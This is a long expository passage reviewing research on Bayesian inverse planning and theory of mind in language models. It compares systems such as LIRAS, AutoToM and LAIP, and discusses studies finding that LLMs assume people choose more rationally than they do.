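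A softer planner did not remove this overconfidence. Ying and colleagues tried values of β from 0.5 to 4, and about 2.8 fitted best overall. The correlation ranged from 0.75 to 0.81 for current beliefs and from 0.64 to 0.80 for initial beliefs, and in both cases it was lowest at β = 0.5. The full model beat both reduced versions at every value, so that ranking doesn't depend on a particular choice of β, although the correlation for initial beliefs is more sensitive to it.

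An observer who assumes that an agent plans can still misread it by being wrong about what the agent knows. In *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind*, Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024) tested an earlier version of the model on 18 similar puzzles whose player always knew where the keys were. Its correlation with people's ratings of belief sentences was 0.92, compared with 0.04 for a rival model that expected the player only to move closer to the gem. In the later puzzles the player has to search for the keys, and assuming full knowledge gives a correlation of only 0.10, because that assumption can't explain why a player would walk up to an empty box.

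### What the researchers told GPT-4o

Ying and colleagues gave GPT-4o the same instructions as the human participants. The instructions listed the rules for keys, doors and boxes, and explained that the player can see the whole map, may or may not know what is in each box, and "knows that the puzzle is solvable". They did not mention short routes or efficiency, so any expectation that the player would act efficiently had to come from the people and the language models themselves.

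Much of GPT-4o's trouble seems to have been in reading the map. When the prompt gave an image and a plain list of moves, such as three steps right and two down, the correlation was 0.28. It rose to 0.48 when the researchers described which gems were behind doors and which boxes the player was approaching or leaving, so GPT-4o no longer had to work out those details itself. Adding people's ratings of the other four sentences raised the correlation only to 0.52, GPT-4o's best result.

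When the researchers replaced the picture with symbolic text of the kind LaBToM uses, the correlation for initial beliefs fell from 0.41 to 0.20, so reading the picture was not the whole problem. GPT-4o also gave high ratings to many sentences that people found unlikely, which suggests that it gave too little weight to evidence against a belief. Such evidence often depends on the principle of rationality. For example, if the player needs a blue key and walks straight past box 1, the player probably doesn't believe that box 1 contains one.

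GPT-4o, prompted without other people's ratings, did better than LaBToM on claims about what the player knew at the start (0.51 against 0.31). LaBToM treats any true belief as knowledge, whereas people seem to require that the player has seen the key. This difference is about the meaning of "know" rather than how the player plans.

### A planner written to order

Ying and colleagues built LaBToM's planner for a single game. LIRAS, a later system from an overlapping team, has a language model set up a planner for each new task. *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) used Gemini 2.0 Flash, a relatively small model, to read the instructions and pictures and write down the environment's rules, the agent's possible goals, what the agent can see and the cost of each action. A separate program then does the inverse planning with the softmax rule.

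The prompt for describing the agent includes the question "How rational is the agent?" The language model has to answer with a temperature, which is 1 divided by β. The researchers explain that a lower temperature means more rational actions, and add that "By default this should be 1." So the assumption is partly in the code, which fixes how the probability of a mistake depends on how bad it is, and partly in the prompt, where the language model only chooses how common mistakes are.

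Like β, however, a temperature means little without a fixed unit of cost, and here the language model also chooses the costs, which can be any positive numbers. Suppose the agent can go straight to its goal or take a detour of two extra steps. At a temperature of 1, it takes the detour 12% of the time if each step costs 1, but only 2% of the time if each step costs 2.

The researchers tested LIRAS on 78 food-truck scenes and 47 astronaut scenes from earlier studies, and on 110 key-and-door puzzles with 100 new participants. They changed the rules of some puzzles in words alone, so that a door needed two keys, a key worked more than once, or a key opened a door of a different colour. In another set, an assistant helped the player reach a gem. They gave the same tasks to o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025.

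The table gives correlations with people's average judgements. In the ablation, Gemini 2.0 Flash writes the same description of the world and the agent, then answers the questions itself instead of passing the description to the inference program. The last column shows how well the average ratings of one half of the participants predicted those of the other half. The researchers could calculate this only for the new puzzles.

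| Task | LIRAS | o3 | LIRAS without inference program | People (split-half) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food trucks: beliefs | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.03 | – |
| Food trucks: desires | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.19 | – |
| Astronauts: rewards | 0.87 | 0.33 | 0.20 | – |
| Astronauts: costs | 0.75 | 0.80 | −0.08 | – |
| Keys: standard rules | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.78 |
| Keys: two per door | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.42 | 0.73 |
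| Keys: reusable | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Keys: different colour | 0.74 | 0.79 | −0.11 | 0.80 |
| Keys: player and assistant | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.73 |

Averaged over the nine rows, LIRAS scores 0.77 and o3 scores 0.63. All of that difference comes from the rows for food-truck beliefs, food-truck desires, astronaut rewards and reusable keys. On the other five, the two score about the same, with overlapping confidence intervals, and o3 scores higher on three. Each half in the split-half comparison has only about ten participants, so its average is noisier than the whole group's average, which is what the models have to predict. Both systems match or exceed the split-half figure on some puzzles, but because of this difference in noise, that doesn't show that they predict people better than people do.

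o3 had no planner to run, so anything it assumed about efficiency came from its training or the instructions. Its better scores show that a language model can reach human-like judgements this way, but they don't show that it used inverse planning. When the researchers asked o3 to justify its answers, they found factual mistakes and illogical statements even where its ratings resembled people's. These justifications are limited evidence, because an explanation written afterwards may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

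An observer can expect a player to take the shortest route and still infer the wrong goal if it miscalculates which route is shortest. That mistake could explain o3's answers on one puzzle, in which the player takes a few steps up and then turns right. If each key works only once, people and LIRAS favour gem B, because a player who wanted any other gem would have gone for the nearer blue keys on the left. If keys are reusable, a single key at the top right opens both doors on the way to gem A, so people and LIRAS rate A and B about equally likely. o3 instead rated A and B about equally likely when keys worked once, and favoured B when they were reusable.

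The ablation's average is only 0.24. Gemini 2.0 Flash could write down the costs, the possible goals and how rational the agent was, but it evidently couldn't reliably work out what followed from them. On four of the five sets of key puzzles, the ablation still scored higher than the same language model without a written description, although the confidence intervals overlap. A stronger model such as o3 might make better use of the description, but the researchers did not test this.

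### Asking how likely an action is

Other systems keep Bayes' rule but replace the planner with a language model, which they use to estimate the likelihood of an action given a goal and a belief. This avoids evaluating every route through a furnished flat, but the standard for sensible action now comes from the language model.

Jin, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *MMToM-QA*, built a system of this kind called BIP-ALM. Their equations describe a rational agent that follows the best possible policy, but the working system uses a language model in place of that policy. They give the model symbolic descriptions of the state of the flat and the person's goal and belief, then read off the probability it assigns to the observed action. They first fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on 1,000 simulated episodes of someone looking for household objects.

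BIP-ALM's predictions about how people act therefore come from its training, as o3's do, but researchers chose the training for BIP-ALM. If the simulated people search efficiently, the model learns to predict efficient searches. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) extends this idea by using small models trained on simulated household behaviour to guide much larger models with up to 405 billion parameters.

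Jin and colleagues tested BIP-ALM on 600 questions with two possible answers each. One question asks whether Emily has been trying to get a wine glass or a cupcake, after she walks past a wine glass on a table without picking it up and heads for the kitchen cabinets. The cupcake is the better answer because she could already have taken the glass. With both video and text, people chose the intended answer 93% of the time and the better version of BIP-ALM chose it 76.7% of the time. GPT-4V, a model from 2023, chose it 44% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing.

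The researchers defined the right answer to each type of question by what a sensible person would do, such as picking up the thing they want when they see it, so a high score means agreement with the principle of rationality. Most participants also agreed with the principle on every question that was tested on people. But the score doesn't show how well the principle would work for inferring the goals of someone who searches carelessly. In a smaller test, three people steered a character through new flats towards goals set by the researchers, and BIP-ALM also worked on their movements. This makes it less likely that BIP-ALM had merely learned the simulator's patterns of movement.

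The multiple-choice format also hides overconfidence in right answers. A survey, *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025), lists the format as a limitation of both BIP-ALM and LIMP, a related system that *MuMA-ToM* (2024) introduced for scenes with several people. A system scores a point if it rates the right option as more likely than the other, and many values of β would lead to the same choice, as at the fork.

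### An assumption stated in words

*AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to stating the assumption in a prompt. It gives GPT-4o (August 2024 version) a person's goal and belief and asks whether a particular action is likely or unlikely. The prompt includes the instructions "any action that does not align with the belief is very unlikely" and "If it's not certain but it's possible, it's likely."

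Together, these instructions require a person's actions to fit their goals and beliefs, but not to be efficient. Someone who wants salmon and believes it is in the fridge should not open the microwave, but they could go straight to the fridge or wander round the table first. Both routes are possible, so both count as likely. Under the softmax rule with β = 1, a detour with 2 units less utility is only 14% as likely as the direct route, so the observer learns something from which route the person takes. A language model that followed the instructions exactly would get no information from that choice.

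GPT-4o may still have rated the detour lower because of its training. In another prompt, Zhang and colleagues ask whether one action is a better next step than another, which makes efficiency relevant again.

The first prompt also makes an exception for people who want to hinder others, treating their actions as likely only when those actions differ from their beliefs. This makes sense for speech, since someone who wants to mislead a housemate about the salmon will name the wrong place. It makes less sense for other actions. A person who believes the salmon is in the fridge and wants to hide it has to go to the fridge. Under the principle of rationality, saboteurs and helpers both act on their beliefs and differ only in their goals. Zhang and colleagues' separate prompt for scenes with several people handles this better, because it treats hinderers as likely to take objects away from where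 others want them.

AutoToM also selects which mental states to include. In one story, Kavya, a florist, sees fresh roses, and then a monkey damages them. She starts arranging them in a bouquet, and the question is whether she believes they are still fresh. AutoToM first includes only the state of the roses, what she observes and what she believes, and gives each answer a probability of 50%. It then adds her action and her goal of making a beautiful bouquet, and the probability that she believes the roses are fresh rises to 97%. The extra information helps only because a florist with that goal would not knowingly use damaged roses.

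The system keeps adding mental states, and then earlier actions, until it is confident enough in one answer or further additions stop helping. With two possible answers and three mental states in the model, it stops once one answer reaches a probability of about 67%. Choosing a model of someone's mind by confidence is risky, because an observer who assumes a very high β will also be confident, whether or not the agent is that rational. Baker and colleagues used a safer check in the maze study when they compared how probable each model made the agents' actual paths.

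AutoToM scored 75.5% on the MMToM-QA questions, while GPT-4o on its own scored 44.0%. AutoToM did about as well as BIP-ALM, but without training on simulated searches. Its gain over GPT-4o was much smaller on BigToM, a set of short stories, where AutoToM scored 86.9% and GPT-4o 82.4%.

### Forward questions and backward questions

The BigToM results suggest that these systems help with inferring beliefs from actions. GPT-4o was much better at predicting sensible behaviour than at working back from it. On questions that run forwards, from what a person has perceived to what they will believe or do, it answered 96% correctly when the person's belief was true and 88.5% when it was false. On questions that run backwards from an action to a belief, such as the one about Kavya, it scored only 63.5% and 62%, while AutoToM, which uses the same language model, scored 73% and 78.5%.

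Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham rely on this difference in *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025). Their system, LAIP, prompts a language model to list a person's possible preferences and then estimate how likely the person would be to take each available action under each preference. LAIP then applies Bayes' rule using ordinary arithmetic.

They tested LAIP on a variant of the food-truck task with three restaurants spread over several rooms. Their instructions explain which rooms connect, which restaurants are visible from where, and that a restaurant is occasionally closed. They ask for hypotheses about "things that you think will direct his actions", which implies that the person has a purpose, but not that he takes short routes. They do not print the prompt for the likelihoods, and that prompt could contain more information.

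In one scene, the person passes the Chinese restaurant, goes far enough to see the Japanese one, then turns back and eats Chinese food. If the Japanese restaurant is closed, the natural explanation is that he likes Japanese food best and Chinese food second. LAIP with GPT-4o gave this explanation 48% of the probability, spread over 20 hypotheses. When the researchers asked GPT-4o for the probabilities directly, it gave the same explanation 1%.

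If the Japanese restaurant is open, the walk makes little sense for anyone with firm preferences. LAIP then gave the same explanation a probability of only 0.3%, and put 42% on three hypotheses under which the person has no firm order of preference, including one that he chooses at random. In the softmax models, every candidate agent makes some mistakes, whereas in LAIP, GPT-4o had proposed an erratic agent as a separate hypothesis, so the observer could switch to it when the behaviour stopped making sense.

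In a second study, Gelpí and colleagues tested seven language models, all from 2024 or earlier, on ten different walks. The study had no human participants, so they compared the models' answers with those of an ideal observer, who assumes that the person takes the most efficient path to a favourite restaurant except for a 1% chance of a random move. GPT-4o's answers had a correlation of 0.94 with the observer's when it was prompted with LAIP, 0.22 when it was asked directly, and only 0.26 when it was given a general instruction to think step by step.

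When the researchers spelled out LAIP's steps in a single prompt, the figure rose to 0.80 for GPT-4o but stayed near zero (0.04) for the small Llama 3 8B. GPT-4o could therefore do much of the backward reasoning when the prompt explained how. Gelpí and colleagues suggest that LAIP would also match people, because similar ideal observers have done so, but this is an inference.

LAIP also did well on the MMToM-QA questions about goals. The most informative ones describe someone who opens a container and closes it without taking anything, so what the person wants is probably not inside. The table gives the percentage of intended answers when people and systems had only the text.

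| Observer | Container closed with nothing taken | All goal questions |
|---|---|---|
| People | 65.0 | 74.0 |
| GPT-4 | 2.7 | 34.0 |
| BIP-ALM with GPT-J | 30.7 | 61.7 |
| BIP-ALM with Llama 2 | 50.7 | 58.7 |
| LAIP with GPT-4 | 80.4 | 67.5 |

GPT-4's 2.7% is far below the 50% that guessing would give, so it was consistently applying a wrong rule. Jin and colleagues suspect that it treated one of the objects inside the container the person had opened as the goal. But the same model did better than people on these questions when prompted through LAIP about actions rather than goals. It seems to have predicted that a person who finds what they want will take it, but not to have used that prediction when asked what the person wanted.

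LAIP still scored lower than people and BIP-ALM when the person had a false belief (46.6%, against 76.7% for people), so reversing the question does not fix every error.

The same method can also keep an observer from inferring too much from a choice. In another of Gelpí and colleagues' tests, Carol wants to book a restaurant for Alice's birthday and has seen her eat four times. Alice once chose Thai food. The other times, she wasn't very hungry, was in a small town with only fast food and coffee shops, or was ill. LAIP put 37% of the probability on Thai and Indian food, two of Alice's real favourites. When asked directly, the model put 62% on comfort food, cheap meals and simple home cooking. As with the shared burrito, an action is weak evidence of a preference when the person had few other options. The test used a single story, and another language model played Alice.

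### What these comparisons leave open

The language models in these studies all date from 2025 or earlier, when models were changing fast. GPT-4o's average correlation with people on the nine LIRAS measures was 0.14, while o3, released about a year later, averaged 0.63. A low score for GPT-4o in 2024 is therefore poor evidence about what a model of late 2026 would do.

The studies also don't isolate the effect of telling a language model that people act efficiently. LaBToM's baseline prompts differ in how fully they describe the scene. The LIRAS ablation removes a whole inference program. AutoToM and LAIP change the questions, the number of calls to the language model and the arithmetic all at once.

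A cleaner test would give one model the same puzzles under three prompts that differ by a single sentence. The first would leave out the player's habits, the second would describe the player as taking the shortest route they know of, and the third would describe the player as often wandering. If the first two prompts produced the same ratings and the third produced less certain ones, the model would be assuming efficiency by default. The puzzles should include pairs like the 2009 mazes with and without a gap in the wall, where a model could not match people's ratings just by using the player's distance to each goal.

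## What language models assume about people when the prompt does not say

When nobody codes a planner or describes one in the prompt, a language model's assumptions about people have to come from its training. *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) tested five models from 2024 on two tasks. In the forward task, a model predicts which of two gambles people will choose. In the inverse task, it infers what someone likes from what they chose. The models predicted far more rational choices than people made, but the best models' inferences closely matched those of human observers.

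### Predicting choices between gambles

The human choices came from choices13k, an existing dataset in which at least 15 people answered each problem, five times each. Liu and colleagues used 9,831 of the problems and treated the gamble with the highest expected value as the rational choice. A gamble's expected value is the sum of its payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. For example, a gamble that pays $40 for certain has an expected value of $40, and one that pays $100 with a probability of 50% and otherwise nothing has an expected value of $50, so the second is the rational choice.

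They prompted the models either to answer straight away or to reason step by step first. The table gives the correlations for the step-by-step prompts. Its last two columns come from the inverse task.

| Model | Predictions and highest expected value | Predictions and people's choices | Inferences and people's inferences (sweets) | Inferences and people's inferences (shocks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
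| Llama 3 8B | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.93 | 0.64 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.97 | 0.87 |

People's choices had a correlation of 0.48 with the highest expected value, compared with 0.94 for GPT-4o's predictions. If Liu and colleagues scored people by the majority's choice, as the arithmetic suggests, the published error figures imply that most people favoured the gamble with the higher expected value in about 74% of problems, while GPT-4o predicted they would in about 97%. The 0.61 in the table seems to use the exact share of people who chose each gamble, so comparing it with the 0.48 does not establish that GPT-4o predicts people better than expected value does.

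Without step-by-step reasoning, the answers were noisy. GPT-4o's answers had a correlation of 0.28 with expected value and 0.48 with people's choices. Liu and colleagues fitted 18 theories of choice to GPT-4 Turbo's answers without reasoning, and the best fit was a mixture that mostly uses the stated probabilities but sometimes ignores them. Reasoning made predictions much more rational and also somewhat more accurate, raising the correlation with people's choices for all four models tested with and without it.

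GPT-4o relied heavily on expected value even when Liu and colleagues asked it what percentage of people would choose each gamble. This format lets the model estimate that 60% of people would choose A. An answer of A or B can't express that, which could make the predictions look more extreme than the model's estimates. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o's percentages correlated at 0.85 with expected value and 0.58 with people's choices.

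In one set of figures in the appendix, the correlation between GPT-4o's step-by-step predictions and expected value is about 0.54, not 0.94 as in the main result. A copying error seems the most likely explanation, because two of these figures are identical to those listed for the correlation with human choices. The correlation with expected value was also between 0.96 and 0.97 in another check, where the prompts gave the person's age and sex.

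### Inferring preferences from choices

For the inverse task, Liu and colleagues reused the 47 choices that Jern and colleagues had asked people to rank by how strongly each suggested a preference. GPT-4 Turbo could not rank all 47 at once, so the researchers had the models compare all 1,081 pairs and ranked the choices by how many comparisons each won.

In one pair, a person takes a bag with a single black sweet and leaves a bag with a red, a brown, a yellow and a blue one. Another person takes the only bag on offer, which has four sweets, one of them black. The first choice is much better evidence that the person likes black sweets. The prompt included the rule that people had to take one of the bags, but nothing about how well people choose.

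With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o's ranking had a correlation of 0.97 with people's and 0.95 with that of a model that inverts a softmax choice rule. When GPT-4o answered straight away, its correlation with people fell to 0.65. When electric shocks replaced the sweets, its ranking had a correlation of 0.87 with people's but only 0.74 with the best rational model's, so GPT-4o may share some of the shortcuts people use.

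The forward and inverse results are compatible because the forward task compares a model with what people do, while the inverse task compares it with what people conclude about others. Liu and colleagues argue that people also overestimate how rational others are. A model with the same bias would agree with human observers but still mispredict human behaviour.

The most direct evidence for this human bias comes from Faro and Rottenstreich (2006), which Liu and colleagues cite. The study found that people's predictions of others' risky choices are closer to expected value than their own choices are. Where people avoid risk, they expect others to avoid it too, but less strongly.

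Suppose 70% of people take the certain $40, human observers predict that 60% will, and GPT-4o predicts that almost nobody will. Both underestimate the share, GPT-4o by far more. Liu and colleagues did not ask people to predict the choices in their dataset, so their results can't show how much of GPT-4o's error human observers share.

The inverse task is weaker evidence for the bias, because a ranking doesn't show how rational an observer expects people to be. In the earlier chocolate example, an observer who assumed a β of 2 became 64% sure of a preference when the person passed up one other sweet, and 76% sure when they passed up four. An observer who assumed a β of 0.5 would be 55% and 59% sure. Passing up four sweets is stronger evidence in both cases, so an observer who thought people chose almost at random would give the same ranking as one who thought they rarely made mistakes.

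Liu and colleagues write that participants in an experiment by Jern and colleagues treated others as almost perfectly rational. The rankings alone can't support that, and participants in another of Jern and colleagues' experiments did not expect others to choose the best option every time. The 0.97 rank correlation does show that GPT-4o and people agree on which choices are informative, and both take account of what the chooser gave up.

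### Expecting rational people or doing the sum

In the forward task, the models had to predict people's choices, and the prompt described each person as choosing "with the goal of maximizing the amount of dollars received". A model that took this literally would predict the option with the highest expected value, whatever it had learned about people. The forward result may therefore partly measure how closely the models followed the description, so it is less informative about their default assumptions than the inverse result is.

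Liu and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to predict the choices of a monkey. Its step-by-step predictions still had a correlation of 0.87 with expected value, far above the 0.48 for real people. They matched people's choices better (0.63) than GPT-4o's predictions for men and women of various ages did (0.53 to 0.55). Liu and colleagues take this as support for their conclusion, since the less rational predictions were closer to what people chose. But there is little reason to expect a monkey to multiply payoffs by probabilities, so GPT-4o was probably solving the problem itself and adjusting its answer slightly for who was choosing.

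The reason for the error may not matter much to someone who relies on the predictions. A designer who used GPT-4o to forecast how customers would respond to a risky offer would get forecasts of overly rational behavior either way. The reason matters more to someone trying to fix the error, because a better prompt might be enough if the model has learned that people are risk-averse but doesn't use this when calculating.

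Maximising expected value is also a narrower standard than rationality. Someone who prefers a guaranteed $40 to a 50% chance of $100 is not necessarily making a mistake, because an extra dollar may be worth less to them the more they have. If the value of money to them is its square root, the $40 is worth about 6.3 and the gamble 5. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) scores whether a language model's preferences are consistent separately from whether it maximises expected value.

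The St. Petersburg game is the classic example of why expected value can be a poor guide. A coin is tossed until it lands heads, and the prize starts at $2 and doubles with every tails. Each possible length of the game adds $1 to the expected value, so the expected value is infinite. *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* (2026) notes that people will pay only a finite amount to play, and few would call them irrational for it.

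Risk aversion probably explains only part of the gap in the gamble study. The prompt described a bonus of 10% of the winnings, so the choice between $40 and a chance of $100 was between $4 and a chance of $10. Such small sums hardly change what an extra dollar is worth to anyone with savings. People also tend to take risks when there is a small chance of a large gain, which ordinary risk aversion can't explain.

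The bonus creates a separate problem, because the prompt set it to zero if the outcome was negative. Suppose one gamble pays $1 for certain and the other has equal chances of winning $20 and losing $30. The first has the higher expected value ($1 against −$5), but the second has the higher expected bonus ($1 against $0.10). If the human participants had the same bonus rule, some who chose the gamble with the lower expected value may have been maximizing their expected bonus.

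### Guessing what other people will guess

In a gamble, a model's own best choice looks the same as its prediction of what a rational person would choose. Number-guessing games can separate the two. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. A player who expects random guesses, averaging 50, should pick about 33. A player who expects everyone else to reason that far should pick about 22. Repeating this reasoning leads to 0, the Nash equilibrium, where no player can do better by changing only their own number. But 0 is a poor guess when the other players stop after a step or two.

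With many players, a sensible guess is two thirds of the average the player expects, so it also reveals what the player expects of the others. Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025) gave this kind of game to language models in *Strategizing with AI*. Audacy's *Study indicates AI thinks humans are smarter than we actually are* lists five: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 4 Maverick. According to Teo's (2026) summary in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, the models guessed about 18 and people about 37.

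A guess of 18 implies an expected average of 27, but against people who average 37, the best guess would be about 25. HSE University, where most of the team works, reports in *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists* that the models overestimated both first-year students and experienced scientists, and often lost by playing "too smart".

In *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, Kim (2025) asked 28 models to play against humans, against other AI models, and against AI models "like you", 50 times each. The table shows the median guesses of five of the models.

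| Model | Against humans | Against other AI models | Against AI models "like you" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 22 | 15 | 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20 | 9 | 7.5 |
| GPT-5 | 21.8 | 0 | 0 |

Twenty-three of the 28 models guessed significantly lower against other AI models than against humans. Kim left two of these, both from the Gemini 2.0 family, out of the main group because their median guess rose again against models "like you". Across the other 21, the median guess was 20 against humans and 0 against AI models. GPT-5 can evidently find the equilibrium, but doesn't expect people to play it. It expected more of AI opponents than GPT-4o did, but its guess against humans was almost the same.

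A guess of 20 implies an expected average of 30, below the average of about 37 in the best-known experiment with people. By that comparison, the models in late 2025 still somewhat overestimated people's rationality, though they expected much less than full rationality. The size of the overestimate depends on who is playing, since expert game theorists guess lower than most people. Kim told the models only that their opponents were human and did not have them play against real people. The game is also famous, and 22 is a standard textbook answer, so the models may have recalled how people usually play instead of working it out.

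Kim interprets the lower guesses against AI models as a sign of self-awareness. A simpler explanation is that the models expect AI opponents to reason further than human ones. People seem to expect this too. Teo's *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) cites an experiment by Barak and Costa-Gomes in which people chose significantly lower numbers against language models than against other people.

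Other studies instead found guesses that were too high. Lu (2025), in *Game-theory behaviour of large language models*, found that agents based on language models reasoned zero to one steps ahead, fewer than people did in earlier experiments. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo tested Qwen 2.5 models of several sizes as stand-ins for human players. The largest, with 32 billion parameters, guessed 44.4 almost every time, well above the human average.

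A high guess doesn't always mean shallow reasoning, however. The target can never be above 66.7, which is two thirds of 100, so a player could rule out every higher number. If the player assumes that the others have done the same, the target can't be above 44.4, which is two thirds of 66.7. Qwen's guess may come from these two steps of reasoning, starting from 100 rather than 50. Lu and Teo tested how the models play, not what they expect of people in particular, so their results don't directly contradict Kim's.

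*Rationality Check!* (2025), a benchmark of rationality in language models, uses a two-player version of the game in which players try to guess two thirds of the average guess. With only two players, the lower number always wins, because two thirds of the average is always closer to it. A player should therefore pick 0 even against someone who guesses at random, so a model's guess can show whether it understood the game but not how rational it expects its opponent to be.

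### What models choose for themselves

If a model predicted people by working out what it would do in their place, as simulation theory proposes humans do, its own choices would be good evidence of what it expects of them. GPT-4o's results in the gamble study fit this idea. When Liu and colleagues asked it to choose for itself, step by step, its choices correlated with expected value at 0.93, almost the same as its predictions for others. But GPT-5's guesses show that a model's own choices can differ from what it expects of people, because it plays 0 against AI models and about 22 against humans.

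Newer studies of models' own choices have mixed results. Tak and colleagues found that letting models reason before answering made their preferences more consistent and closer to expected-value maximization. But the Qwen 3 model they studied most closely strongly preferred an option with known odds to one with unknown odds, even though the expected values were the same. In a gambling task in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025), GPT and Gemini models were more averse to risk than people, while Claude and DeepSeek models sought risk.

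*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) suggests that people and most models differ mainly in how consistently they choose, rather than in their attitudes to risk. The study fitted a measure of decisiveness, equivalent in role to β, separately for gains and losses. For people it was 0.53 for gains but only 0.022 for losses, so their choices between losses were close to random. GPT-4.1's value for losses was 39. An observer using one β for all of a person's choices would therefore trust their choices between losses far too much.

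Models and people can also do worse in the same situations. *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, across 144 simple two-player games, play followed game theory less closely as the games became more complex. The correlation was similar for people (−0.44) and for models that answer without extended reasoning (−0.40 to −0.42), but much weaker for GPT-OSS, a reasoning model (−0.18). If people make more mistakes in harder games, an observer that has little trouble with those games must allow for mistakes it would not make itself.

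Language models can make humanlike choices for different reasons than people do. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) had 12 models choose between standard and premium versions of products. Cues such as describing the purchase as a treat made the average model more than twice as likely to choose the premium version as cues that made the purchase sound routine. According to the theory of human choice they tested, a treat has this effect because it makes people care more about quality and less about price, but only 26% of the combinations of model and cue showed both changes. Step-by-step reasoning did not reliably make the models less sensitive to such cues, so it doesn't bring every kind of choice closer to the rational standard.

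Studies of current models also need to separate predicting people from playing against them. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) does this for 20 models, including Claude Opus 5 and models from the GPT-5.6 family. In one task, a model predicts the choices of real players in economic games. In another, it tries to beat recorded human players at guessing two thirds of the average. General-purpose models predicted people's average behaviour more accurately than models trained on behavioural data, but they underestimated how much people differ from one another. An observer with this fault could know that people guess 37 on average and still read far too much into a guess of 60, much like an observer who assumes too high a β.

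## Agents who plan badly: replacing random noise with a model of mistakes

An observer who uses the softmax rule explains every mistake as a random choice, and lowering β makes such choices more likely. This explanation works well enough for a wrong turn that the agent soon corrects. But some mistakes happen because the agent didn't think far enough ahead, and these can be good evidence of its goal.

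### One key and two doors

In *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021) showed people an agent in a maze with three gems. Each key opens one door and then disappears. The red gem is behind two doors, one after the other. The agent could collect two more keys before it sets off, but it uses the key it has on the first door and gets stuck at the second.

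As soon as the agent opened the first door, people concluded that it wanted the red gem, even though they knew it could no longer reach that gem. Under a Boltzmann model of the agent, the probability of red fell and the probability of yellow rose, because yellow was now the only gem the agent could reach without a key.

The softmax rule scores a step by the best route that remains after it. Once the key is gone, no route to the red gem remains, so if the agent wants red, opening the door has infinite cost and zero probability at any β above zero. An observer who sees the agent open the door therefore has to rule out red permanently, however strongly the agent's earlier steps suggested it.

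A programmer can avoid the zero by giving failure a large but finite penalty. Suppose opening the door wastes 4 units if the agent wants yellow and 20 if it wants red. Suppose also that the agent's only alternative is the best action for its goal, and that the two goals are equally likely beforehand. The table's last column gives the observer's confidence after one ordinary left turn at the fork from the earlier section.

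| β | Chance of opening the door if it wants yellow | Chance if it wants red | Posterior for red | Posterior for A after one left turn at the fork |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.018 | 0.000000002 | Below 0.001 | 0.88 |
| 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.55 |
| 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.505 |

Lowering β only moves the observer's belief back towards 50%, so the opened door never becomes evidence for red. It weakens the inference from the ordinary left turn just as much.

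Now suppose the observer keeps β at 1 but thinks that 30% of agents who want the red gem plan only as far as the first door. The chance of opening the door is then about 0.3 if the agent wants red and still 0.018 if it wants yellow, so the observer becomes 94% sure of red. Opening the door is a serious mistake under either goal, but only an agent who wants the red gem has a reason to make it.

### Sequential Inverse Plan Search

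In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) built an observer that infers an agent's goals while assuming the agent is boundedly rational. This means the agent plans for a while, acts on the plan it has so far, and then plans again.

The agent first draws a random search budget, the number of situations it will examine before it stops planning. In the main tests the average budget was 38. It then searches outwards from its current position with a noisy version of A*, a standard route-finding algorithm. For each situation it could reach, the agent adds the distance to get there to a rough guess of the distance remaining, and it tends to explore next from the situations with the lowest totals. When the budget runs out, it keeps the plan that leads to the last situation it chose. It follows this partial plan until the plan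 ends or something unexpected happens, then draws a new budget and searches again.

In the maze, the agent wastes the key because it bases its rough guess of how much work remains on its distance to the gem and ignores the doors. A square just beyond the first door looks promising, so an agent with a small budget may stop planning once it has found a route there. With a larger budget, it is more likely to discover the second door and fetch the other keys first.

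This model still uses an exponential rule, but applies it to which situations the agent explores while planning. The chance of exploring a situation falls exponentially with its estimated total cost. Only this exploration is random, and the agent carries out the resulting plan exactly.

The observer's method is called Sequential Inverse Plan Search, or SIPS:

1. The observer draws a set of hypotheses. Each has a goal, drawn from the prior, and an empty plan, and all start with equal weight.
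2. Whenever the agent moves, the observer runs each hypothesis forward by one step. If a hypothesis has run out of plan, the observer extends it with the same limited search that the agent uses.
3. The observer multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability of what it saw, given what that hypothesis predicted. It allows for small errors in its own observations, so a near miss keeps some weight.
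4. The observer adds up the weights for each goal and rescales the totals to get the posterior.
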